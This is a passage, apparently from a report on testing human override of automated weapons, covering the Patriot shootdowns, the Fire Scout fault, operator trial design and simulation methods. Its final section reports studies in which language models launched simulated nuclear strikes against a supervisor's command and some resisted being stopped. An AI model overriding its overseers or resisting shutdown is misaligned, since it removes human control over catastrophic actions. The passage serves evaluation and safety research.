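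A race condition seems to have caused the best-documented failure of a lost-link routine. On 2 August 2010, the Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, in Maryland. FlightGlobal (2010) reported that ground operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off. The helicopter should have returned to its airfield and landed, but it flew 23 miles into restricted airspace near Washington. The operators regained control by switching to another ground station. According to The Register, a command apparently arrived just as the helicopter was about to start its lost-link routine, which then never ran.

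The fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006. A demonstration of the helicopter flying home after someone cuts the link would have missed this fault, because the fault required both a lost link and a badly timed command. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fault occurs only if the command arrives within a particular half-second, and that the ground station sends one command every 30 seconds. A link cut at a random time would trigger the fault 1 time in 60, and 30 such cuts would miss it about 60% of the time. It is much better to vary the timing systematically. If the team moves the command in steps of 0.1 seconds, from 2 seconds before the routine starts to 2 seconds after, it needs 41 runs, and about five of them will hit the half-second.

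The Navy restricted the helicopters' operations and changed the software. It also moved the flights to Yuma, Arizona, according to Military Periscope's *Fire Scout UAVs Ready To Return To Flight* (2010). The move put the tests farther from Washington, but only the software change could remove the fault.

For the battery, the team should cut the link before, during and after the cancel signal. It should also cut the link after an approval to fire and check what the launcher does with that approval when contact returns.

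The team needs to test the override against jamming of different strengths to find the level at which it starts to fail. It can start at the middle setting and halve the remaining range each time, moving to a stronger setting if the order gets through and a weaker one if it doesn't. With 100 settings, seven halvings are enough to find the level, although the team will need several runs at each setting because a weak signal sometimes gets through. These runs are deliberately difficult, so they shouldn't count toward the estimated failure rate.

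A delay uses up the operator's spare time. In the worked example, the operator typically has 8 seconds to spare, so the team might add delays of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. The team should also watch what happens to orders that arrive too late. If the battery reuses track numbers, a late order to cancel track 14 could stop the battery from firing at a real missile that now has that number.

Trials with conflicting orders test the requirement as much as the equipment. For example, the operator might cancel an engagement while a commander at another console approves it. A cautious rule is that a cancellation stands until somebody with authority gives a new approval. The team sends the two orders in both sequences and almost simultaneously, and checks that the launcher follows the rule each time.

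If a display fails, the crew will quickly notice a blank screen, but a frozen one can look normal while the aircraft moves on. The team should freeze the picture during an engagement and see whether the battery detects the fault, warns the crew and stops firing automatically. The team can also make the screen show "held" while the firing circuit is live, to see whether any other signal would reveal the error.

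A recall is less likely to stop every unit when there are many of them. If each of 30 drones obeys a recall with probability 0.99, and their failures are independent, the chance that all 30 obey is only 74%. A shared radio channel could lower that chance further, because 30 acknowledgements may arrive together and block each other.

Stopping can also create a hazard. When the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats in May 2025, some rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* More than a dozen idled, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. The idle boats became a potential hazard to other vessels, and personnel were still towing them ashore at 9 the next morning. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. In a follow-up report,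 four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software configuration.

In July, a drone boat stalled during another test off California. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat hit it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water, Reuters reported. Idling may be a reasonable safe state for a single boat on open water. To test a group, the team also has to stop one boat in the path of the others and check that they avoid it.

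The Navy had publicised a successful demonstration of software for one type of drone boat in April. L3Harris and Anduril both supplied software for that type, so the demonstration may have involved a different product from the one that failed in the harbour. Even a successful demonstration of the same product could have missed all three failures if it used a few boats that were already at sea and kept moving. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the June and July accidents involved human error as well as software failures, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. Testing each company's part separately would not reveal a fault in how the parts connect.

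The team should first inject the six faults one at a time, so that it can tell which one caused a failure. It should then inject them in pairs, because the Fire Scout's routine failed only when two events coincided. At ten runs per pair and 12 minutes per run, testing all 15 pairs takes 30 hours, about half as long as the 299 basic trials.

### Comparing the logs with the recordings

After the trials, the team matches every event in the battery's own log with the observers' recordings. Suppose the probe on the cancel switch recorded 473 presses, the receiver beside the launcher picked up 472 signals, and the launcher's log lists 470 cancel orders. The link lost one order, and two arrived but don't appear in the log. Even if the launcher held fire on all 473 occasions, the team has to find out what stopped it in those three cases.

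The times can also show when an override only appeared to work. If the voltage in the firing circuit dropped 0.3 seconds before the cancel signal arrived, something else stopped the launch. The observers should keep that trial in the published record but not count it as a successful override.

The June boat accident shows why the recordings have to start at the operator's console. The Navy said at first that the boat had "received an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The Navy did not answer when reporters asked whether the command came from a person or a malfunction. A log on the boat could show that a command had arrived, but investigators would need a recording from the dock to see whether somebody had pressed the wrong control.

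The observers should store copies of all the raw recordings before anyone matches them, and two analysts should do the matching separately. If a recording is missing, the team shouldn't fill the gap from the battery's log, because the trials are supposed to check that log. The plan should specify in advance whether a trial with a missing recording counts as a failure or has to be repeated. If repeats are allowed, the observers need to check that recordings don't go missing more often when the battery fires.

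## Testing whether operators intervene in time

In the worked example, most of the airfield battery's failures come from the operator and almost none from the cancel switch. The operator must notice that something is wrong, believe it despite the software's contrary label, have the authority to cancel, and press the switch before the launch.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft, although the crews' controls were working. Several official inquiries examined the shootdowns, and earlier tests had already revealed much of what went wrong.

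### The Tornado and the F/A-18

The Patriot system defends an area against aircraft and missiles. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on it for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that in semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In Iraq, the Army used Patriot mainly against ballistic missiles, but crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

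At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's screen identified it as an anti-radiation missile heading directly at the crew. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft are meant to answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew fired, killing both airmen aboard the Tornado.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the long chain of causes that the RAF's board of inquiry found. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered models from all over the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's crew didn't know that the aircraft's transponder had a fault. The battery couldn't send a second, unencrypted query because it didn't have the codes loaded. Its communications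 equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery's crew had to reach headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and saw little of the wider air picture.

The sources disagree about how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence says about one minute. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) says less than 10 seconds, and The Cove, an Australian Army website, counts three minutes from the misclassification to the aircraft's destruction. They may be measuring different intervals. An evaluator recreating the case would have to settle this first, because a crew that fails with 10 seconds might succeed with 60.

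According to the board, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so the crew needed only to wait. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice with false alarms. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules, and that nobody was disciplined. That finding is fair to the crew, but it also means that following the existing rules did not prevent a crew from killing two allies.

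After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an extra check before each shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. In April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare for a possible shot, but in automatic mode the first available launcher fired at once. The interceptor searched for the missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

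An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, and he doubts that the crew knew they had fired at an aircraft. Central Command's investigation concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, as Ricks reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). If all three relied on the same false track, their agreement was not independent confirmation that the target was a missile.

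The two crews failed at different points. The crew that shot down the Tornado saw nothing on their screen that contradicted the software. In the other crew, the tactical director hesitated but didn't know or remember what the order would do in that mode. A trial in which an official tells the operator to press cancel wouldn't detect either problem.

### What the earlier tests had missed

American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the invasion. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and the other two hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so. It called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success.

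The board also pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged. With so many more sorties than missiles, even very accurate software raises false alarms. If it mistook only 1 sortie in 4,500 for a missile, it would raise about nine, as many as there were real missiles. Operators would then need to doubt about half the alarms, but the Army had trained them to trust the system.

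Most of these weaknesses were known before the war. According to Hawley, operational tests had shown that the software misclassified tracks, and the Defense Science Board says the electronic query had performed poorly in many exercises. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the software's mistakes and never tested whether they could. Testers mostly gathered operators' opinions through questionnaires. They set human errors aside as training problems to fix later, and most were never fixed.

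Hawley had warned about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he has a stake in this account. But the Defense Science Board independently criticised the largely automatic operation and the training, and recommended giving operators more control.

The Army then changed the software, the training and the chain of command, and tested a new version in 2006. Hawley took part in the evaluation and reports that friendly-fire incidents like those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent" during the test. In fiscal 2010, DOT&E found that Patriot had become too complex for its operators' abilities and training. As of 2017, friendly-fire incidents still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when crews faced unscripted events they hadn't trained for.

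### Experiments on trusting the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence for it.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They practised five times with feedback, then judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. After most answers, a supposed team member, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, recommended an answer that might be right or wrong. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

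People switched 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% among those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25% among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make operators trust it more.

Switching wasn't always a mistake, though, because some of the advice was right. People also had good reason to listen to an adviser, since they identified only 53% of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, when guessing would have given 50%.

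In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same experiment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets switched little more than half as often as the civilians, at 14% against 23% in the paper's summary tables and 6.5% against 11.6% in a separate comparison in its text. The cadets switched more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5%) than when it was still in testing (4.6%), but this made little difference to the civilians.

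Kahn and colleagues think the academy's training may explain this, but say they can't prove it. Skill is at least as plausible an explanation. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly and the civilians 52%, so the cadets needed advice less. The cadets were also volunteers earning a small course bonus, and they took the survey three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar.

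These results transfer only partly to the airfield battery. The cadets are future officers, but they were filling in a 12-minute survey, with nobody's life at stake. They also formed their own judgments before they saw any advice. The battery's operator sees the software's label first and has to overrule it if it's wrong, which is probably harder. The experiments are good evidence that people's reliance on a machine varies with their background and training, but we can't estimate the battery's failure rate from them.

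Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An update that improves the battery's classification software could therefore make the operator less likely to catch the errors it still makes.

### Rare faults and slow reactions

People are also more likely to miss things they rarely see. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, much as airport screeners search luggage for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1 image in 100 did. In 2013, Wolfe's group found the same effect in newly trained airport screeners, so training alone doesn't remove it.

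The number for a missile crew could be higher or lower than 30%, because watching moving tracks is a different task from searching still images. For an evaluator, the direction of the effect matters more than its size. If half of the tracks in a trial are misclassified, operators will probably perform much better than they would on an ordinary night. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for a study of the Patriot shootdowns, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

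Research on automated driving has measured how long people take to resume control. Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond to the car's request to take over. Most of those studies staged urgent situations. When Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over with no emergency ahead, the drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds.

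The slowest driver would have missed the battery's 20-second limit, even though the average was within it, and a requirement of 1 failure in 100 depends on the slowest responses. The drivers were also alerted to take over, whereas the battery gives no warning when its software misclassifies an aircraft, because the software doesn't detect its own mistake. Takeover times therefore help estimate how long an alerted operator needs to decide and act, but not how long an operator takes to notice the mistake.

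Zhang and colleagues also found that drivers responded faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. The same would probably happen to missile crews, which would make them hard to test.

### The surprise problem

An operator who has caught one false label will look for others, so later trials no longer test an unsuspecting operator. Advance notice can also spoil a test, because the results then show only what a warned crew can do. DOT&E noted that the crew in a test of Patriot's protection against hacking had known about part of the test beforehand.

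If only the first fault is a fair test, each operator yields one valid trial. If 59 operators who have never seen the trial all cancel in time, the zero-failure bound on the failure rate is about 5%. Showing that the battery meets its requirement of fewer than 1 failure in 100 would take 299 such operators, all cancelling in time. An air force with ten batteries and 12 trained operators for each has only 120, and even if all of them succeeded, the bound would be about 2.5%.

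The evaluator should choose operators at random from the duty roster, after they have finished the same training as everyone else. Students or retired officers are not suitable substitutes, because the claim is about the operators who will actually sit at the console. Those operators also need to be competent. Hawley describes test units whose members had completed every training event but still fell short of the required performance, which makes a system look worse than it is. The air force shouldn't send its best crew either, because hand-picked experts would make the system look better than it is.

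So the evaluator has to test each operator more than once and try to keep the faults unexpected. The schedule described earlier, with one fault every 12 minutes, is far too fast for this, because any operator would soon be waiting for the next one.

### A workable trial

In a slower design, 60 operators each work five four-hour shifts in the mixed set-up described earlier, with real consoles and simulated tracks. A computer places faults at random, with a 1 in 4 chance of one in each hour. Shifts average one fault, but about a third have none. Operators can't predict a fault from what happened in earlier hours, so they have to stay alert throughout the shift.

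The operators know that the exercise may include errors, but not when or what kind. The faults should vary, because an operator who has seen one broken transponder will check the next silent aircraft more carefully. In some trials the software could mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, and in others it could report a missile that doesn't exist, as happened before a Patriot hit the F/A-18. The Defense Science Board recommended training with "unbriefed surprises" after the Patriot shootdowns, and such surprises also suit a test. The evaluator also has to keep operators from learning about the faults from earlier groups, for example by giving later groups different scenarios.

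The rest of each shift should resemble ordinary duty. The screen should show a realistic number of tracks, including some real attacks that the battery ought to engage. Operators should have their usual radio calls and work some shifts at night. Testers also need to check whether junior operators will use their authority to cancel an engagement under pressure, for example by having an officer on the radio support the software's label in some trials.

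The trial must also use the same division of labour between operator and AI as the battery in service. *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) simulated a vehicle crossing a minefield with different arrangements between a person and an AI. In some, the person had to approve the AI's choice, and in another, the person could only veto it. Changing the arrangement significantly changed the results, even though the AI's technical performance stayed the same. The person was simulated too, so the numbers don't predict how a crew would perform, but they are a good reason not to apply results from a mode that requires approval to one that only allows a veto.

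The design produces about 300 faults in 1,200 operator hours, which takes 120 hours, or three working weeks, with ten consoles running at once. Applying the earlier correction for repeated runs to each operator, with the same correlation of 0.1, makes the 300 faults equivalent to about 214 independent trials. If there were no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1.4%. The evaluator should also report the results for each operator's first fault separately, because operators are least prepared for that one. Success in all 60 of these trials would give a weaker bound of 4.9%. If operators do clearly worse on their first fault than on later ones, the later results are too optimistic.

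An evaluator with several systems to test can use the same operators on more than one. Someone trained on both the battery and a drone console could face a first fault on each. This saves recruitment and travel, though a success at the drone console doesn't count towards the 299 needed for the battery. Faults on one system may make the operator more suspicious of the other, so half of the operators should start with the battery and half with the drone.

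The results need three separate scores:

| Result | What the operator did | Share of |
|---|---|---|
| Missed override | Never cancelled an engagement of a friendly aircraft | All friendly aircraft that the software misclassified |
| Late override | Cancelled it after the last moment at which the battery could stop | All friendly aircraft that the software misclassified |
| Needless override | Cancelled an engagement of a real missile | All real missiles that the battery engaged |

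The battery's requirement counts both missed and late overrides as failures, but an operator who misses errors may need a display that shows the evidence behind the label, while one who cancels late may need fewer tracks. Without the third score, an operator who cancelled every engagement would get a perfect result and leave the airfield undefended. In trials with false tracks, where there is no aircraft, the evaluator can score missed and late overrides the same way.

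Even this trial is easier than real duty. It presents a fault every four hours, while the battery in the earlier example misclassified a friendly aircraft once every two years. Faults in the trial are therefore more than 4,000 times as frequent, and operators in service will be less alert. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting pictures of weapons into screeners' X-ray images during normal work. An air force could keep inserting faults into routine exercises, which would provide new results every month and keep crews in the habit of doubting the software. Inserting faults during live duty would be too dangerous unless the battery could never fire at a simulated track.

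### Can a human veto keep up?

The battery's operator has 20 seconds for one track. People who review targets for AI-assisted strikes usually have no fixed limit, but they keep receiving new recommendations. On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

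Field reports show how fast targeting has become. According to a 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in drone and camera footage, while people still validate the targets and assign the weapons. The article asks when exhausted analysts would start to "rubber-stamp" the results, and says this has already happened in Gaza. According to Kahn and colleagues, US commanders in the war with Iran reportedly used the Maven Smart System to get targeting information in minutes instead of hours or days.

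The pace alone doesn't show whether reviewers have enough time. At 12,000 a week, a single reviewer working around the clock would have 50 seconds for each, but ten reviewers working at once would have more than eight minutes. Many of the 12,000 will also never become targets, because Ukraine has to ration its munitions.

The available evidence on staffing suggests less review, though. Kahn and colleagues write that before the war, an American corps using Maven with 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in Iraq. Most of those 2,000 probably weren't checking targets, but some of them might have noticed an error.

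The evidence from Gaza is also disputed. Early reports said Israeli officers had only seconds to check targets suggested by a program called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and that the program's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, slowing down the reviewers would have changed little.

Supporters of automation argue that waiting for human approval can lead to deaths. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drones attack incoming Russian drones without a person approving each intercept. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring such approval during a mass attack could lead to more civilian and military deaths than letting a supervised system fire within a fraction of a second. Hawley, despite his criticism of Patriot, agrees that large missile attacks can overwhelm operators and that defending against them requires a high level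 of automation.

People can also overrule a machine that is right. In 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

The two sides partly have different situations in mind, and scores from the operator trials can show in which ones a veto helps. Suppose operators cancel 80% of engagements of friendly aircraft in time, but also cancel 2% of engagements of real missiles. If losing an aircraft is as bad as letting a missile through, the veto does more good than harm whenever the software misclassifies more than one friendly aircraft for every 40 real missiles. In Iraq in 2003, with two mistaken engagements and nine real ones, such a veto would have been well worth having. It would do more harm than good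 against a swarm of several hundred drones in airspace closed to friendly aircraft.

Requiring approval is riskier in a mass attack than allowing a veto, because missiles can get through while requests wait for an answer. If operators can answer only 70 of 100 requests in time, a system that needs approval would not fire at the other 30 tracks. A system that fires unless somebody objects would engage all 30, including any friendly aircraft among them.

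For software that recommends targets, an evaluator can test whether human reviewers catch wrong recommendations. The evaluator replays recorded footage in an exercise and adds recommendations that are known to be wrong, such as an ambulance labelled as a missile launcher. Suppose the reviewers see 950 sound recommendations and 50 wrong ones. If they reject 95 of the sound ones and 5 of the wrong ones, they have rejected 10% of each, so their review is no better than chance, however long they spend on it. If they instead reject 45 of the wrong ones, the review works at that pace. The evaluator can then increase the pace until the reviewers start to miss more, and the armed force can use the result to limit how many recommendations each reviewer receives per hour.

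## Testing behaviour in crises that cannot be staged

The crew in the operator trials know they are in an exercise. A computer generates the tracks, and the test team does the jamming. The airfield battery could meet its requirement of fewer than 1 failure in 100 under these conditions and still fail in a real attack.

Crises are rare, so they provide little data. They also differ from tests, so test results may not carry over. Finally, the system, its crew or the enemy may behave differently when the stakes are real. An evaluator has to treat these three difficulties separately, because a remedy for one can leave the others unsolved. A million simulated trials make up for a lack of data, but any mistake in the simulator can affect all of them. A more realistic simulator doesn't help if the software can detect that it is in a simulation.

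Test results can fail to carry over to other conditions even when the developers were careful. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical weapon whose developers train it on many landscapes but check it only in temperate parts of Europe. Each round of adjustments fits it more closely to those parts of Europe. It may do badly in the tropics, although its training data included them, and nobody will notice until it is used there.

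Enemy jamming is also hard to reproduce in a test. The test team jams the battery's link with equipment it already knows about, but an enemy will look for whatever blocks the cancel signal best and may not use it until the first night of a war.

### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's missile-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them it was a false alarm, although he had no proof. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warnings.

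Petrov had no weapon to stop. His override consisted of rejecting a machine's warning before anyone could base an order on it.

A test team could have sent five false launch warnings to the officer's console without knowing that reflected sunlight could cause them. That would have tested the officer but not the satellite. The reflections depended on a rare alignment of the satellite, the sun and the clouds, which a simulator would have included only if somebody had already thought of it.

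Petrov also reasoned that a real American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and he knew that the warning system was new. A test with 200 false launches would have removed his best argument, so we can infer little from his success with five about how he would have handled 200. The ground radars showed nothing, but real missiles would have taken several more minutes to come within their range.

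Fear would have been the hardest part of the crisis to reproduce, because an officer in an exercise knows that he will be safe whatever he decides. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people aboard, and Soviet leaders were seriously worried about an American attack.

Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he had thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even. He also said he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues had learned to give and obey orders. His decision, often cited as evidence that people make good safeguards, is one success in one trial, which is compatible at 95% confidence with a failure probability of up to 95%.

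### Searching for rare failures

Simulations can make up for some of the missing data if they concentrate on the conditions in which failures occur. Importance sampling does this by simulating rare conditions more often than they would occur in reality, then weighting the results to correct for the difference.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the enemy jams the battery's link during 1 override in 1,000. The override fails in 20% of those cases and never fails on a clear link. The override's true failure probability is then 0.001 × 0.20 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000.

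An ordinary simulation of 10,000 overrides would include about ten with jamming, of which about two would fail. There is a 14% chance that it would show no failures at all. With importance sampling, the evaluator tells the computer to jam half of the overrides. About 5,000 then have jamming, and about 1,000 of them fail. Because jamming is 500 times as common in the simulation as in service, each failure counts as only 1/500 of a failure:

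1,000 × (0.001 / 0.5) / 10,000 = 0.0002

The answer is the same, but the typical error falls from about 70% of the estimate to about 3%. An ordinary simulation would need about 5.6 million runs to match that precision. Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, combined the technique with machine learning to test automated cars and reported evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than usual.

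The estimate depends, though, on the figure of 0.001, which the evaluator supplied. Suppose the enemy actually jams 1 override in 10. Each failure then counts as 0.1 / 0.5, or one fifth, and the same 1,000 failures give a failure probability of 2%. The same simulated battery, which was well within its limit before, now fails twice as often as its requirement allows.

The estimate also depends on how accurate the simulator is. If real jamming blocks the cancel signal in 40% of cases instead of the simulated 20%, the true probability is double the estimate. A danger that the simulator never produces, such as a frozen display, adds nothing to the estimate, however often it occurs in service. The simulated failures are therefore more useful than the percentage, because engineers can replay each of the 1,000 on the test rig, find out why the signal didn't get through and fix the cause, even if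 nobody knows how often the enemy will jam.

Adaptive stress testing uses an algorithm to search for dangers, so the evaluator does not have to guess beforehand that jamming is the danger, as importance sampling requires. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced the method in *Adaptive stress testing of airborne collision avoidance systems* (2015) and used it to search for simulated flights in which a collision-avoidance system failed to keep two aircraft apart.

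For the battery, the algorithm might choose a disturbance every half-second, such as a burst of jamming, an extra track or a delayed radio call. The simulator then works out what the battery does next. At the end of the run, the algorithm gets a large bonus if the launcher fired on the friendly aircraft. If the launcher held fire, the algorithm loses points for every second left to spare. The algorithm also loses points for unlikely disturbances. These penalties use the logarithms of the disturbances' probabilities, so adding the penalties is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

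Over thousands of runs, the algorithm learns which sequences of plausible events lead to failure. It would select weak jamming (1 in 100) just as a second track appears (1 in 10) over a single extraordinary burst of jamming (1 in 100,000), because the combination is 100 times as likely. A search like this might have found the badly timed command that disabled the Fire Scout helicopter's lost-link routine, if the simulator had run the helicopter's real software.

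The result is a list of likely ways to fail. It doesn't give the total probability of failure, because the algorithm doesn't add up all the other ways, and an empty list doesn't prove that the system can't fail. Testers also have to simulate the operator, so the method provides more evidence about the machine's part of the override chain than about the human part.

Both methods need a probability for every disturbance. People can at least debate how often an enemy will jam a link. But a language model's advice can also depend on the wording of an intelligence report, and it is much harder to estimate how often a nuclear crisis will produce a report with a particular wording.

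### Language models in simulated crises

Because researchers can't put a language model into a real nuclear crisis, they describe one to it in text. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) established the approach. In each simulation, eight copies of a model each ran an invented country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear strikes. All five models tested escalated at the start, sometimes suddenly. The models are now long out of date, and the researchers called the work a proof of concept.

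*Nuclear Deployed* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave a single model the power to take a catastrophic step and tested whether it would take it, including after a supervisor had said no. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had models play rival leaders in a nuclear crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest study, asked models multiple-choice questions about escalation and three other areas of nuclear policy.

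| Study | Models | Amount of testing | Act counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 5, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 | 10 simulations per model in each of 3 scenarios | Nuclear strikes, as a share of all actions | None by GPT-4 or Claude 2.0; 0.1–0.2% for two others; about 7% for a version of GPT-4 without safety training |
| Xu and colleagues | 12 | 14,400 simulations | Catastrophic acts, including acts against a superior's command | Models took catastrophic steps that nobody had induced, and sometimes violated a superior's command |
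| Payne | 3 (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash) | 21 games, 329 turns | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | 8, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 380,560 answers on all four topics | Choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use in a crisis | 8–23% of answers, depending on the model; nuclear use alone under 2% |

Of the four studies, only the one by Xu and colleagues involves anything like an override. Fujimoto and Benz note that models in its simulations launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's command. Each such strike is both a failed override and dangerous automation, so a low rate isn't enough. If, hypothetically, a model disobeyed in 2 of 1,000 independent runs, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 0.6%. The model would meet the battery's limit of 1 failure in 100 but not the separate claim of no dangerous automation.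 The published version of the study, *Nuclear Deployed!* (2025), adds that stronger reasoning often made catastrophic behaviour more likely. In other experiments, some models have resisted being stopped.

The supervisor's refusal reached the model as text. If a written instruction is the only barrier, the override depends entirely on the model following it, which is another reason to keep AI out of the abort path.

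Payne found that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games, but in all eight of its games with a deadline. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he couldn't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. Still, an evaluator who tested a planning program only in exercises without deadlines could get a badly misleading result, because real crises nearly always have them.

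The models also never chose any of the game's eight concessions, which ranged from a small gesture to complete surrender. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold". They were less likely to start an all-out nuclear war, which happened three times. Two of these wars resulted from a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a model's choice with a more violent one, although some of Payne's footnotes describe them as the models' choices.

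Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the answer options in a different order each time. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the questions about escalation. For 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a program recommends restraint in a demonstration, that is therefore weak evidence of what it will recommend when a second officer asks the same question. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often, so consistency isn't a sign of restraint.

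The figures of 95% and under 2% look contradictory, but one counts games and the other counts single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and both players chose an action each turn, which makes about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, there would be one in

1 − 0.98^31 ≈ 47%

of the games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the design. Payne's players had something to win, reacted to each other and could lose everything at a deadline, while Jensen and colleagues asked about one decision at a time.

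### Objections to the simulations

The most practical objection is that the researchers used careless prompts. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model with little safety training. When they told it to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score dropped by 57% and it stopped using nuclear weapons. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, reduced the score by up to 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

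They are right that a model's behaviour in a bare game is a poor guide to its behaviour after careful configuration. But their evidence is thin, because they tested one model and ran only ten simulations for each change. Even if none of the ten includes a nuclear strike, the upper bound on the probability of a strike is still 26% per simulation. Added sentences can also make a model more likely to escalate. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as an option, the share of nuclear answers rose by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

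A frightened staff officer is likely to add alarming but plausible sentences to a prompt. The evaluator should therefore freeze the prompt, temperature and software version, and then test what happens when users add such sentences.

Other critics blame the design of the games. A model that has to pick from a fixed menu can't ask for more information or offer a conditional deal. In Payne's games, somebody always won, so a model that refused to give ground may just have been trying to win. Jensen and colleagues tested the effect of their own menu by adding "None of the above" to a sample of questions. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 28 of 72 on the other topics. But for 28 of these 40 answers, at least one of two reviewers thought the model's own suggestion came closest to the option it had usually picked before. The menu therefore distorted some answers, but probably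 not most.

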